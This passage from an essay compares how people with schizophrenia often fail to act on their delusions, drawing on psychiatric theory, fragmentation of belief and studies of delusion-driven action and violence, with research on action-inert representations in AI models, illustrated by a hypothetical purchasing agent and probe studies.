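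Take the purchasing agent again. It can order from a cheap supplier, whose factory it thinks has probably closed, or from a dearer one that is certain to deliver. The cheap order saves £200 if it arrives. Let p be the agent's probability that the factory has closed, and L the cost of an order that never arrives. Compared with the dearer supplier, the expected value of the cheap order is:

200(1 − p) − Lp

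Suppose the agent's probability p that the factory has closed is 0.9. At first, a failed order costs nothing, because the supplier refunds the money and the warehouse has plenty of stock. The cheap order is then worth £20 on average, and the agent places it. Later, stocks run low and a failed order costs £100. The same order is now worth £20 − 0.9 × £100 = −£70, so the agent goes to the more expensive supplier. Throughout, p stays at 0.9.

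The table adds what would happen if researchers overwrote the agent's representation of the closure, so that p fell to 0.1.

| Cost of a failed order | Closure intact (p = 0.9) | Closure overwritten (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | +£20: order from the cheap supplier | +£180: order from the cheap supplier |
| £100 | −£70: order from the dearer supplier | +£170: order from the cheap supplier |

While a failed order costs nothing, overwriting the representation doesn't change the agent's order, so the representation is action-inert in that situation. Once a failed order costs £100, the same representation determines which supplier the agent orders from. Ordering from a factory that had probably closed was at first the better choice, given the agent's objective.

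A new tool could have the same effect as a new payoff. An agent that can only approve or reject orders from a fixed supplier has little use for the news that another supplier has closed. The news becomes relevant as soon as the agent's developers let it choose suppliers.

Researchers could test the prediction by raising only the cost of a failed order, leaving the model's weights and the notice about the factory unchanged. If the agent still orders from the closed factory, they would need to check that it understood the new cost. They could do this by running a second set of trials in which the instructions state directly that the factory has closed. If the agent switches suppliers in those trials, but not when it has to rely on the notice in its records, then it has the motive and the opportunity to switch but fails to use the notice. That result would count against the motivational explanation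 for that agent.

If the prediction is right, an agent might handle thousands of orders without the closure affecting any of them, because failed orders carried no penalty. Once a penalty was introduced, the closure would begin to affect orders, even if nothing inside the model had changed beforehand. This would be a leak if the developer had meant to keep the closure out of purchasing decisions.

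## The view that the mind keeps separate sets of beliefs for separate situations

The man who went out for an ice cream said that agents were waiting to kill him, but he acted on a much lower estimate of the danger. Perhaps his mind held both estimates and used them in different situations. Two groups defend explanations of this kind. Phenomenological psychiatrists, who study mental illness by describing how patients experience it, think that people with schizophrenia live in two realities with different standards of truth. Some philosophers make the more general claim that every mind has several stores of information, each available only in some situations or tasks. They call this division fragmentation.

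### Two realities

Louis Sass, the psychologist who revived interest in double bookkeeping in the 1990s, describes two sets of mental books. As Porcher explains it, patients enter most of their thoughts in the first book, where they check them by standards they share with other people, and these thoughts have the usual links to reasoning, action and feeling. In the second book, patients suspend the shared standards, and the usual links lapse. The philosopher Philip Gerrans gives the example of a violent headache that makes someone think "I have a brain tumour". If the thought is in the first book, the person soon drops it after remembering a blow to the head at boxing practice. A thought in the second book would stay, because the person isn't committed to dropping it when a better explanation turns up.

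This would explain both why a delusion survives counterevidence and why it doesn't guide action. But Sass describes beliefs in the second book as lacking links to action, so we still need to know why a thought loses those links when a patient enters it there.

Gallagher (2009), in *Delusional realities*, builds on the psychologist William James and the social theorist Alfred Schütz, who held that people live in several realities besides the everyday one. Someone absorbed in a play, a novel or a video game has strong feelings about events that have no bearing on their everyday life. Gallagher thinks that a patient enters a delusion in a similar way, but never returns from some delusions to everyday reality. On Currie's account, the patient mistakes an imagining for a belief about the ordinary world. Gallagher thinks the delusion may not be about the ordinary world at all, so a theorist who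 calls it a false belief about everyday reality has picked "the wrong world".

If Gallagher is right, patients who return to everyday reality should be able to see how strange the delusion sounds. Porcher quotes an interview with a man who maintained that duplicates had replaced his house and his family. When the interviewer asked what he would say to someone who didn't believe it, the man called the disbelief "perfectly understandable". He said he felt he was "concocting a story" when he told it, and would find it extremely hard to believe from anyone else. He also happily ate the food his supposed impostor wife gave him. On Gallagher's account, he did this in everyday reality.

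Gallagher presents this as a framework for explanations, not a causal explanation. It leaves open why some people can leave an alternative reality at will and others can't. In *Why We Are Not All Novelists* (2015), he suggests that novelists have better control of the mechanisms involved than patients do. Without that difference, the comparison with fiction would imply that all novelists are delusional. *Gallagher on Delusional Realities* (2012), a blog post about the chapter, raises another problem, which is that Gallagher sometimes describes a separate world that the patient enters and sometimes a changed way of living in the shared world. The difference matters for the man at the kiosk because he could have left a separate world behind when he went out, whereas a changed way of living in this one should have gone with him.

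A person with delusions may not have just two sets of beliefs. In the lecture *Delusions and Double Book-keeping*, Sass argued that there is no single delusional world, and that things can seem less than real in many ways, which are unstable and change into one another.

Parnas and colleagues reject the comparison with fiction, because patients often find the psychotic reality truer and more profound than the shared one. They compare a patient's certainty to the certainty of being in pain, which evidence about the outside world can't correct. One of their patients, a woman in remission, said in a teaching interview that she was now free of strange ideas. Her illness had begun with a feeling that someone had bugged her telephone. When the supervisor asked why anyone had bugged it, she said she still asked herself that. Parnas and colleagues trace the second reality to an unstable sense of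 self, in which some of a patient's own thoughts and feelings come to seem alien.

Sass (2014), in *Delusion and double book-keeping*, offers a different explanation of how the two realities coexist. He connects the pattern with derealization, the sense that the world is not real. According to Stephensen (2023), in *Madness and its Double*, he argues that patients experience both realities as unreal, so neither threatens the other. She objects that this does not fit what patients say about their psychotic experiences.

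### What patients say

Stephensen and colleagues collected such descriptions systematically. They recruited their 25 patients, 8 inpatients and 17 outpatients, from psychiatric services in the Copenhagen area. The patients' average age was about 31. Stephensen interviewed each patient for one to four hours, covering a fixed list of topics but letting them describe their experiences in their own way. The three researchers then went through the transcripts and agreed on the main themes.

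Twenty-four patients lived in two realities, and the researchers could not establish whether one other patient did. Of the 24, 18 took the psychotic reality to be a deeper or truer layer of the world. One called it "some sort of understanding of how everything in the world is connected", and thought that supernatural beings were deciding what happened. The other six described a private inner world and did not claim any special insight from it. One of them compared it to a film that keeps running inside during dinner with the family.

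Most of the patients could tell their psychotic experiences from ordinary ones and knew that other people did not share them, but this did not make them doubt the experiences. One patient, asked how they had believed that they were Jesus or chosen for something great, said, "It is a truth like 'gravity exists.'" Another said she could now see that it made no sense for her frontal lobes to consist of starlight, but deep inside she still felt that they did. She expressed both views together, so she hadn't simply moved from one reality to the other. Patients said they felt most at ease when the two realities were in balance and they could keep them separate. In those periods, they did not usually act on their psychotic experiences in the shared world.

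The researchers excluded acutely ill and agitated patients, patients under coercive measures, and patients whom a court had sentenced to psychiatric treatment. They therefore left out many of the people whose separation was most likely to have failed. They also had no comparison group, such as people with delusional disorder, devout believers or people who daydream a great deal, some of whom might also describe living in two worlds. Parnas and colleagues had already published their theory, and the researchers planned the interviews around the experience of double reality. The interviews are good evidence of how these patients describe their lives, but they can't show that the experience is specific to schizophrenia. The researchers also didn't observe whether the patients' conduct matched their descriptions.

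### Fragmentation in ordinary minds

The case for fragmentation began partly with a puzzle in logic. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If people believed everything that followed from their beliefs, a single contradiction would leave them believing everything, which doesn't happen. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis uses his own mistake as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis says that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. No situation called up all three. When he finally put them together,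 he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

The same thing can happen without any contradiction. A man might tell his neighbour over breakfast that Mill Street is closed all week, then drive to work by his usual route twenty minutes later and meet the barrier there. The table shows which facts he could use in each task.

| Fact | Telling his neighbour the news | Driving to work |
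|---|---|---|
| Mill Street is closed all week | Available | Not available |
| His route to work goes along Mill Street | Not available | Available |
| Mill Street runs past the station | Available | Available |

He has to combine the first two facts to see that he needs another route, and neither task makes both available. He knows everything he needs and wants to get to work on time, so neither ignorance nor lack of motive explains the mistake. If his neighbour had asked, "How will you get to work, then?", he would have recalled both facts and probably planned a detour.

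Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), argue that we need a table of this sort to describe anybody's state of mind. A list of what a person knows is not enough to predict what they will do, because information can be available for one purpose and not for another. Most people can confirm at once that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt". Far fewer can name an English word with that ending when asked, although they know how to spell "dreamt".

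In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum treat the division as a fact about how memory stores beliefs, one that psychologists can investigate. They think a person's surroundings help determine which store is active, and that several stores can contain copies of the same belief.

The best-known experiment on surroundings and memory gives this only weak support. In 1975 Godden and Baddeley had divers learn word lists either on land or underwater, and the divers remembered more when tested where they had learned them. But Jaap Murre repeated the experiment for a paper published in 2021 and did not find the effect. The everyday examples are better evidence that access to information depends on the task than that it depends on the place.

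Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that a mind may do better with fragmented beliefs, however much memory and processing power it has, if it automatically believes what it perceives or reads and only afterwards rejects what turns out to be false. Some theorists took the experiment with the red and black statements about an offender to suggest that people form beliefs in roughly this way. If such a mind kept all its beliefs in a single store, each false input could immediately affect every decision. With several stores, it can hold a new belief in one and check it against the others before it spreads.

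Some information is cut off more thoroughly than this. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich discusses the rules of grammar that, on some theories, people use to understand speech but cannot state. Suppose a woman knows that one such rule, if correct, would prove the linguist Noam Chomsky wrong. Her language system may use that rule, yet she will not conclude that Chomsky is wrong, because her general reasoning has no access to the rule. A question from a neighbour would not help her reach that conclusion. Delusions are not like this, since patients can state them and often reason from them.

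### How well fragmentation fits double bookkeeping

If fragmentation is right, the man at the kiosk drew on a set of beliefs that included the agents when he talked about his situation, and on a separate set that he used for errands when he wanted an ice cream. Stephensen quotes a similar observation by Bleuler, that patients know both the real and the falsified state of affairs and answer "according to the circumstances" with one, the other or both.

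The woman who spoke of starlight also told Stephensen about three creatures that lived in her bedroom, where the laws of physics did not apply. Because all of this happened in the bedroom, she could close the door to her apartment and go to a demanding job. A place marked the boundary between realities for her, but objects may also mark one. *Multiple Realities and Hybrid Objects* (Cermolacce, Despax and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an everyday object that is also part of a delusion can help a patient switch between realities. *Delusional Realities, World-Traveling and Transitional Objects* develops this suggestion and its possible use in psychotherapy.

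But other cases are hard for the theory to explain. If a patient believes that agents have surrounded the hospital, stepping outside should be a strong reminder of them. If a patient believes that the nurses are poisoners, being handed food by a nurse should bring that belief to mind. If these cues don't call up the delusion, the boundary between sets of beliefs can't simply follow the topic. It might follow the kind of activity, so that talking calls up the delusion and eating or walking does not, but this is a guess made to fit two anecdotes.

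A general weakness of this view is that anyone who does two inconsistent things can be said to have a separate store for each. The table about Mill Street has three facts and two tasks, so it has six cells, each of which could read "available" or "not available". One of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill it in would fit whichever facts the man used or failed to use, so filling it in afterwards explains very little. The theory becomes informative when it predicts what someone would do in a task that nobody has tried yet, such as taking a detour after the neighbour's question.

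The two-realities view and fragmentation also differ on whether the division is a disorder. Lewis found it in his own beliefs about a street. Parnas and colleagues accept that most people have inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone might support both the equal redistribution of wealth and unrestricted capitalism. But they argue that such beliefs still follow accepted rules of reasoning, whereas the psychotic reality does not, and they regard double bookkeeping as characteristic of the schizophrenia spectrum.

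One way to compare the two is to look at what happens when a person notices that their beliefs conflict. Lewis corrected his. If a patient's two realities have different standards of truth, there should be nothing to correct. Parnas and colleagues cite a patient who told the nineteenth-century psychiatrist Esquirol, "You are right, but you cannot convince me," which fits the idea of two standards. However, they also describe a patient who heard her mother talking about her when her mother was somewhere else. Her mother denied saying anything, and the patient was distressed because she didn't know whether to believe the voice or the denial. She treated them as conflicting answers to the same question, which is hard to explain if she judged them by different standards.

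Timing is another point of disagreement. Bleuler described a patient who cursed a hospital doctor, taking him for a shoemaker he hated. As soon as the patient stopped, he knew perfectly well what the doctor had been doing throughout. Phenomenological psychiatrists take such cases to show that both orientations operate at once, whereas Lewis's fragments are active one at a time. A defender of fragmentation could say that cursing the doctor and watching him were two simultaneous tasks. But the more finely we divide tasks, the more easily the view can fit any behaviour.

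Fragmentation explains why a delusion has limited reach better than it explains why the delusion persists despite what else the person knows. The two views could therefore each be right about part of the pattern. A delusion may fail to affect the errands of someone with schizophrenia for the same reason that the man's belief about the roadworks failed to affect his drive, while the certainty of the delusion may have a different cause that is part of the illness.

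### When consistency removes a protection

Phil Goetz's essay *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), published on the forum LessWrong, argues that keeping beliefs from guiding action may do some good when the beliefs are badly wrong. Goetz argues that every culture passes on some ideas that would be dangerous if people acted on them fully, along with habits of not doing so. People who grow up in a religion learn which of its commands to ignore. An adult convert learns the commands without the habits and may carry them out. Someone who values reason may do the same after noticing that they profess a belief without living by it and deciding to be consistent.

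In a post on the same forum, *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), Anna Salamon gives more weight to the drawbacks. Some compartmentalization is accidental, because no mind can update every belief each time it learns something. Some persists because keeping a pleasant belief away from unwelcome evidence is rewarding. Salamon argues that reducing both kinds helps people act more effectively and believe more accurately. Goetz's own examples also show drawbacks. Americans long professed that all people are equal while keeping slaves, a case in which a good belief failed to guide action.

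Walling a belief off from action can protect a person when acting on it would do great harm if it were false. Suppose a belief is 90 per cent likely to be true, and that acting on it gains 10 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. Acting on it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so a person who never acts on the belief does better than one who always does. Someone who weighed the stakes would decline to act even without a wall. The wall matters most for people who treat their beliefs as certain, and many patients report being certain of their delusions.

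The argument clearly applies to psychosis, though neither essay is about it. Someone who tries to make a delusion and everyday life consistent could give up the delusion or start to live by it. The woman with delusional disorder who thought her tap water was toxic lived by her delusion, and it grew. Parnas and colleagues advise clinicians not to dismiss psychotic experiences as mere errors, and to help patients find a balance between the two realities. That advice fits Goetz's argument, but the evidence here consists of cases and clinical opinion. A trial comparing the two approaches would be much better evidence.

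### Cues and combined tasks in an AI system

The prediction for AI is again an inference. If a model's information is fragmented, whether it uses a fact should depend on cues in the context, even when those cues are unrelated to the fact's truth or importance.

Suppose the purchasing agent learned during further training that a supplier's factory had closed. Researchers could give it the same order to place under two headings, "Supplier review" and "Weekly stock order", with the same prices, objective and penalty for failure. Suppose it orders from the closed factory 5 per cent of the time under the first heading and 60 per cent under the second. A missing motive would not explain the difference, because the payoffs are identical. The researchers could then change the agent's representation of the factory from "closed" to "open". If fragmentation is the right explanation, orders from that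 factory should rise sharply under "Supplier review" but hardly change under "Weekly stock order", because the representation is action-inert only under the second heading.

If the agent keeps separate sets of beliefs for separate tasks, a single task that needs both sets should bring them together. If a manager asks it to review each supplier's condition and then place the week's orders, it should recall the factory's closure during the review and still be able to use that information when it orders. If it describes the closure correctly but orders from the factory anyway, separate sets of beliefs for each task probably don't explain the mistake.

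Lewis needed to bring the fragments together only once, because he remembered the result. A model whose weights stay fixed may combine the two stores in one conversation but have them separate again in the next, unless it saves a note of the result. A developer who wants the agent to use the closure would therefore do better to have it check what it knows about each supplier before every order than to correct it once.

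A developer who wants to keep the two sets of beliefs separate has the opposite problem. Suppose the closure is fictional, and the agent is meant to treat it as true only in planning exercises, which are marked by a tag in the prompt. The agent might keep the sets separate through thousands of exercises and thousands of ordinary orders. But if someone then asks it to use what it learned in last month's exercise to improve this month's purchasing, it needs both sets, and it could place real orders as if the closure were real.

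One of Bleuler's patients, whom Stephensen describes, faced a task of this kind. She had made a rag doll that she considered the child of an imaginary lover, and when he supposedly left for Berlin, she wanted to send the child after him. She first went to the police to ask whether it would be illegal to send it as luggage instead of on a passenger ticket. She could not have asked this without both her delusion and a sound knowledge of railways and the law.

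## How often patients act on delusions, and what makes them do it

The three explanations so far all start from patients who do not act on their delusions. For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists assumed that such patients were typical. Bleuler wrote that patients who claim to be dogs rarely bark, and Parnas and colleagues still hold that patients usually never act on the delusions typical of schizophrenia. There was little evidence either way until a group at the Institute of Psychiatry in London measured how often patients acted on their delusions.

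Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, checked every acute admission to the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley hospitals for seven months, and later added a third hospital. They found 98 adults with a psychotic illness and at least one delusion that did not simply reflect their mood. Fifteen refused to be interviewed or were too thought-disordered, which left 83. Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most to them, and an interviewer asked whether it had led them to do certain things, such as writing to someone or moving house, or had stopped them from doing others, such as going to work.

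Sixty per cent reported at least one action of either kind (half, according to the paper's abstract), and 20 per cent reported three or more. Over a third had stopped meeting friends because of the delusion, and about as many had tried to stop what they believed was happening. A quarter had tried to protect themselves, and 18 per cent had hit someone. The interviewers relied on the patients' own accounts and did not judge whether an action followed logically from the delusion.

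Patel (2019), in *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia*, used the same questionnaire with 77 patients in India and found that 51 (66 per cent) had acted on their delusions. *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* (2023) reports 61 per cent for another group. In a sample of about 80, chance alone can easily shift a figure by ten percentage points, so these results agree well. But if the questionnaire leads patients to misdescribe their behaviour, it probably did so in both India and London.

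### When patients and their families disagree

To check the patients' own accounts, Wessely and colleagues also found an informant for 59 of them, usually a close relative, and asked what the patient had done in the month before admission. The informants' interviewers did not know what the patients had said. Four clinicians then rated whether each patient's behaviour was linked to their delusions. On their majority ratings, about half of the 59 had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion, and 77 per cent had acted on some delusion.

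The clinicians' task was difficult because a delusional action can look ordinary. One patient, who believed that the IRA had him under surveillance, wore a green tie for protection. Another believed that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air". He had behaved unusually, but it is hard to say what such a belief would lead anyone to do, so the researchers classed him as not having acted on it.

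The patients' and informants' reports showed no clear association (P = 0.55). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce an association at least this strong 55 per cent of the time. With only 59 people, a weak link could have gone undetected, but a strong one probably would not have. If the two methods were independent and each classed half of the patients as having acted on their delusions, they would agree on about half of the patients.

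One 22-year-old woman believed that people were trying to harm her with occult powers, but denied having acted on this belief. Her parents reported that she had assaulted them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about her parents' use of diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman believed her neighbours were impostors. She said she had asked them who they really were and had looked for somewhere else to live. Her sister had noticed neither of these things, and reported only that the woman bought food in certain shops and ate food for diabetics, although she was not diabetic.

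These cases show that patients' reports of whether a delusion affects what they do can be unreliable. A researcher who believed the first woman would have recorded that her delusion had no effect on her actions. Asking families instead would not solve the problem, since the second woman's sister missed some actions because she was not there to see them. Wessely and colleagues think the two methods would disagree even if both were accurate. Patients decide for themselves which of their actions came from the delusion, while outsiders have to infer motives from what they saw.

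Patients who reported aggressive actions did, however, tend to be the ones whose informants described violence. Similarly, Patel's patients were more likely to have acted on their delusions if an informant said they had been frightened or violent. Patients and informants may agree more about violence because it is hard for anyone in the household to miss.

*Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, a review of research on patients' awareness of their illness, gives a more recent example. Patients answered 90 short surveys over 30 days about what they were doing. Those who were alone in more than 90 per cent of the surveys rated themselves as better at using public transport and shopping in stores than patients who were more often out with other people. The patients were rating their abilities, not reporting particular actions, but the ratings suggest how much a patient's account can differ from their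 daily life.

If the purchasing agent says that the factory closure played no part in an order, its report could be wrong in the same way.

### Avoidance as a form of action

A man who thinks a gang is watching his street may respond by no longer going out, which his family might not find strange. Psychologists call this a safety behaviour, something a person does to reduce a perceived threat. In a study of 100 patients with persecutory delusions, 96 reported using at least one safety behaviour in the previous month.

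*Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders* (2026) lists seven categories in the questionnaire for these behaviours: avoidance, protecting oneself within a situation, escape, compliance, help-seeking, aggression and delusional actions. Avoidance is the most common. According to *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia* (2025), a clinical trial report, 92 per cent of patients in the original study avoided situations, and 68 per cent protected themselves within a situation, for instance by making themselves less visible. While planning the trial, the researchers consulted people who had lived with such delusions. Their impression was that patients often protect themselves within a situation without recognizing it, so they added direct questions about the most common examples.

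The proportion of patients found to act on their delusions therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as acting. The 1993 interview included some avoidance, such as not meeting friends, but it did not go through everyday situations in this detail. It also covered every kind of delusion, and a persecutory delusion gives a person more to avoid than most others do. Both differences help explain the gap between 60 and 96 per cent.

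Avoidance counts like any other action in the definition of an action-inert representation, because the definition compares how likely an action is with and without the representation. If a woman would take the bus on 80 per cent of mornings without her delusion, but takes it on 10 per cent with it, the delusion is far from inert. On a morning when she avoids the bus, though, an observer would see only that she stayed at home.

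Published cases make acting on delusions look rarer than it is. Buchanan (1996), in *The phenomenological correlates of acting on delusions*, points out that the literature is mostly anecdotes, and that people write up actions that are violent or otherwise attract attention. They are unlikely to describe a patient who gradually withdraws from everyone because of a delusion.

Avoidance can also keep a delusion going. Buchanan suggests that acting on a delusion may test it and so help the patient recognize it as a symptom. But a person who escapes a feared situation never finds out what would have happened had they stayed. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* gives the example of someone who concludes, "The reason I wasn't attacked was because I quickly got off the bus".

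A clinician could easily mistake such withdrawal for apathy, and some of the apparent lack of motive discussed earlier may be avoidance. In the group of 100, patients who used more safety behaviours were more distressed but did not differ in negative symptoms (the losses of drive, speech and feeling that schizophrenia can bring). If loss of drive generally kept patients from acting on their delusions, we might expect those with more negative symptoms to use fewer safety behaviours. However, staying at home takes little drive, so the result is only weak evidence against the motivational view.

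### Evidence, doubt and fear

To find out what distinguishes the delusions that people act on, the London group also compared how 79 of the patients experienced their delusions with what they had done about them (Buchanan, Reed and colleagues, 1993, *Acting on Delusions. II*). Patients who reported acting on their delusions were more likely to know of evidence for them and to have looked for it. They were also more likely to become less certain when someone challenged the delusion, and to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of it.

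Surprisingly, patients who wavered were more likely to act. If acting required complete certainty, they would have been less likely to. Perhaps patients who look for evidence and can be shaken by an objection are treating the delusion as a claim about the shared world, where they can do something about it. Patients whose delusion belongs to a separate reality would have no reason to look for evidence in the shared one.

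But every one of these associations disappeared when informants, not patients, described the behaviour. Informants may have missed too much, or patients who talk readily about their delusions may also tend to report more evidence, feelings and actions, whatever they actually did. Looking for evidence is also itself an action, and someone who has confronted a neighbour has a motive to find reasons afterwards. The findings are a good source of hypotheses, but they do not show that wavering or fear causes anyone to act.

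The content of a delusion also seems to matter. On the clinicians' ratings, patients were more likely to act on a main delusion if it was persecutory. Patients with grandiose delusions were less likely to have acted on any delusion. Bleuler's examples were all grandiose, patients who believed they were kings, popes or generals, so his impression that patients rarely act may partly reflect the cases he chose. Wessely and colleagues caution, though, that their result does not show that people seldom act on a grandiose delusion itself. They tested many associations, and at least one pair of results was contradictory. Delusions of catastrophe were associated with more aggression in patients' own reports, but with less delusional action in informants' reports.

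Buchanan's review of the theory of action draws on the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argues that to act, a person needs a cue as well as a belief and a desire. A questionnaire about beliefs and feelings would miss this cue, which McGinn calls a "noticing". For example, a man may believe that his drinking is ruining his health and want to stop, but do nothing until a friend dies of a haemorrhage. Häfner and Böker, who studied 263 violent patients with schizophrenia in the 1970s, thought that some of them were especially likely to act when they perceived an immediate threat to their lives. A patient might therefore hold the same delusion, with the same fear, for months before something prompts him to act on it.

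### Anger and violence

Few of the actions patients take on their delusions are violent, but researchers have studied violence far more closely than avoidance. Most people with schizophrenia and related illnesses are never violent, and *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) notes that substance use accounts for much of their higher rate of violence compared with other people. Of the 59 patients in London with an informant, 2 had been seriously violent before admission, and 17 had shown minor violence. Based on the informants' accounts, patients who had acted on their delusions were no more likely to have been violent than those who had not.

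Simone Ullrich, Jeremy Coid and colleagues studied 458 people with a first episode of psychosis in a deprived inner-city area. *Threat Delusions Linked to Violence in First-Episode Psychosis*, in Psychiatric News, reports that 12 per cent had been seriously violent in the year before their first contact with mental health services. Serious violence was more common among people who believed that someone was spying on them, persecuting them or conspiring against them, and among those who were angry because of such delusions. Fear, anxiety and elation were not linked to serious violence, and depressed people were less likely to be violent.

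This does not necessarily conflict with the London finding that patients who acted tended to be sad, frightened or anxious, because that study counted every kind of action and this one counted only violence. Emotion may influence what a person does about a delusion as well as whether they do anything. For example, a woman who thinks that her neighbours are spying on her might stay indoors if she is frightened, or confront them if she is angry.

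In the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, researchers followed 1,136 people after they left psychiatric wards, assessing them before discharge and five times afterwards. Delusions at one assessment did not predict violence in the following period. Ullrich, Keers and Coid (2014) confirmed this in *Delusions, Anger, and Serious Violence*, but when they compared delusions with serious violence in the same period, they found that six kinds of delusion were associated with it. The odds ratios ranged from 1.62 for the belief that someone was spying on the patient to 1.95 for the belief that the patient had special powers. If 5 in 100 patients without a delusion were seriously violent, an odds ratio of 1.9 would mean that about 9 in 100 patients with the delusion were.

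When the researchers controlled for anger, most of these associations became much weaker, though the one with belief in special powers did not. The reanalysis suggests that delusions matter to violence mainly while they are active and make the person angry, and that the effect does not last until the next assessment. Psychosis explains little of the violence even among the few patients who are repeatedly violent. In the same data, it immediately preceded only 12 per cent of 305 incidents involving 100 such patients.

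Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2018), in *Shifts in positive and negative psychotic symptoms and anger*, followed 409 patients for a year after they left secure hospitals in England and Wales, where they had been detained after violent or criminal behaviour. Fourteen per cent were violent in the first six months. Before adjusting for anger, patients whose suspicion or ideas of persecution had grown worse were more likely to have been violent (odds ratio 1.76). After adjusting for anger, that association was no longer significant, but anger was still associated with violence. In a separate analysis of the same group, Ullrich, Keers and colleagues (2018), in *Acting on delusions*, estimated that anger explained 84 per cent of the association between persecutory ideas and violence.

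This figure has at least two possible explanations. A delusion could make a person angry, and the anger could lead to violence, in which case the delusion would guide action in the ordinary way, by supplying a motive. Anger could also come first and lead to both persecutory ideas and violence, in which case removing the delusion would leave the violence unchanged. Coid and colleagues find the first explanation more plausible, but they also suggest that a rise in anger may sometimes come before a delusion and shape its content. Their measurements were six months apart, so they could not determine which came first.

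Two other problems limit what these studies can show about causes. The symptom ratings for the 409 patients came from staff and case notes, not from the patients themselves, so the researchers had to infer delusions and feelings partly from behaviour. Psychiatric News also quotes Ullrich and colleagues as saying that no available instrument can distinguish anger caused by a delusion from anger that is part of it. If anger is part of a man's conviction that his brother has betrayed him, it makes little sense to ask how he would act on the belief without the anger.

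### When the two realities collide

In the interviews with 25 Danish patients, Stephensen and colleagues repeatedly heard that the separation between realities was weakest before a hospital admission. The psychotic world became increasingly invasive and harder to control, until the two realities merged. One patient, who spoke of living "inside my own head", said she could normally tell what was real but sometimes got confused and did not know where she was. Parnas and colleagues observe that this is also when patients may act out a delusion in their immediate surroundings.

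Patients could lose the separation and still be aware of the shared world. Many said that while psychotic they had been acutely aware of what was going on around them, but had found it difficult to communicate this.

None of the 25 was acutely psychotic when interviewed, so these are memories of a confused period. Still, the studies of violence are consistent with them. *Association of Violence With Emergence of Persecutory Delusions in Untreated Schizophrenia* (Keers, Ullrich and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that violence by patients with psychosis is more common during acute episodes. In the group of 409, only 6.7 per cent of patients whose symptoms stayed stable were violent, and the more symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations increased, the more likely violence became.

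This largely reconciles the 60 per cent with Bleuler's impression. The London patients described the weeks before an acute admission, when the separation is most likely to fail, and some were probably admitted because of something they had done. The Danish study left out acutely ill patients. Samples of newly admitted patients therefore overstate how often people act on their delusions over the course of an illness, and samples of stable outpatients understate it.

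Estimates of how often patients act on delusions could differ widely depending on when the patients are interviewed. In an invented example, patients are acutely ill for one month in every twelve, and 90 per cent of them act on a delusion in an acute month, compared with 20 per cent in a stable month. A researcher who interviews new admissions would report 90 per cent, and one who interviews stable outpatients would report 20 per cent. The true figure for an average month would be (90 + 11 × 20) ÷ 12, or about 26 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured the real values by following the same patients through both phases.

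### Which explanation the evidence supports

The argument that delusions are not beliefs is weakest here, because the evidence on avoidance suggests that delusions that don't affect behaviour are much rarer than the famous cases imply. A defender can still point to individuals like the man at the kiosk. Currie could also reply that imagining sometimes produces avoidance, as when someone who has watched a horror film won't go down to the cellar. But a patient who stays indoors for months because of an imagining is treating it as a belief.

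The findings on emotion favour the motivational view, which predicts that patients will act on a delusion when it arouses a strong enough feeling. Coid and colleagues also found a small effect that fits Bleuler's remarks on flattened feeling. After adjusting for changes in delusions and similar symptoms, they found that patients whose negative symptoms had increased were slightly less likely to be violent (odds ratio 0.95). A rise in anger could cancel this effect. The effect applies only to violence, however, and patients with more negative symptoms did not use fewer safety behaviours.

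The association between acting and looking for evidence fits the two-realities view better. So do patients' reports that they acted on their delusions during acute episodes because the two realities had merged. Fragmentation better explains why patients and informants disagree. The young woman who denied doing anything about the occult powers had complained about them to the police. If her mind kept what she did at home apart from what she could recall in an interview, she might have denied it sincerely. But embarrassment, forgetting or fear of a longer hospital stay would explain her denial just as well.

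Acute episodes do not show whether the motivational view or either of the two accounts of separation is right, because fear and anger often rise at the same time as the separation fails. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask patients several times a day how they feel, how real the delusion seems and what they are doing. Coid and colleagues recommend this method for establishing the order of events. If patients began to act on a delusion when it was no longer separate from everyday life, without feeling more fear or anger than the day before, that would count against the motivational view. If they acted only when the fear or anger grew stronger, however real the delusion had already seemed, that would count against the idea that separation alone had kept them from acting.

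## Whether models hold information that they do not act on

The studies of patients had to rely on what patients and their families said. Researchers can read and change the internal activity of an open language model, and in 2026 several groups did so to look for information that a model holds but does not use. Nobody had trained these models to keep information from guiding their behaviour, so any action-inert representations in them arose by accident.

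There is some reason to expect models to hold information that they do not act on. A language model learns from all kinds of text, so it picks up distinctions that help with some texts but are irrelevant to the task someone later gives it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

Decoding such a property does not show that the model uses it, so researchers also need to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, they may have edited the wrong pattern or missed a second copy, so it is easier to show that a representation affects behaviour than that it doesn't. A null result is more convincing if the same kind of edit changes behaviour elsewhere in the model.

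### Hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, for instance because of a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's answers flagged 65 of these, so its sensitivity (the proportion of hazardous cases flagged) was 45 per cent.

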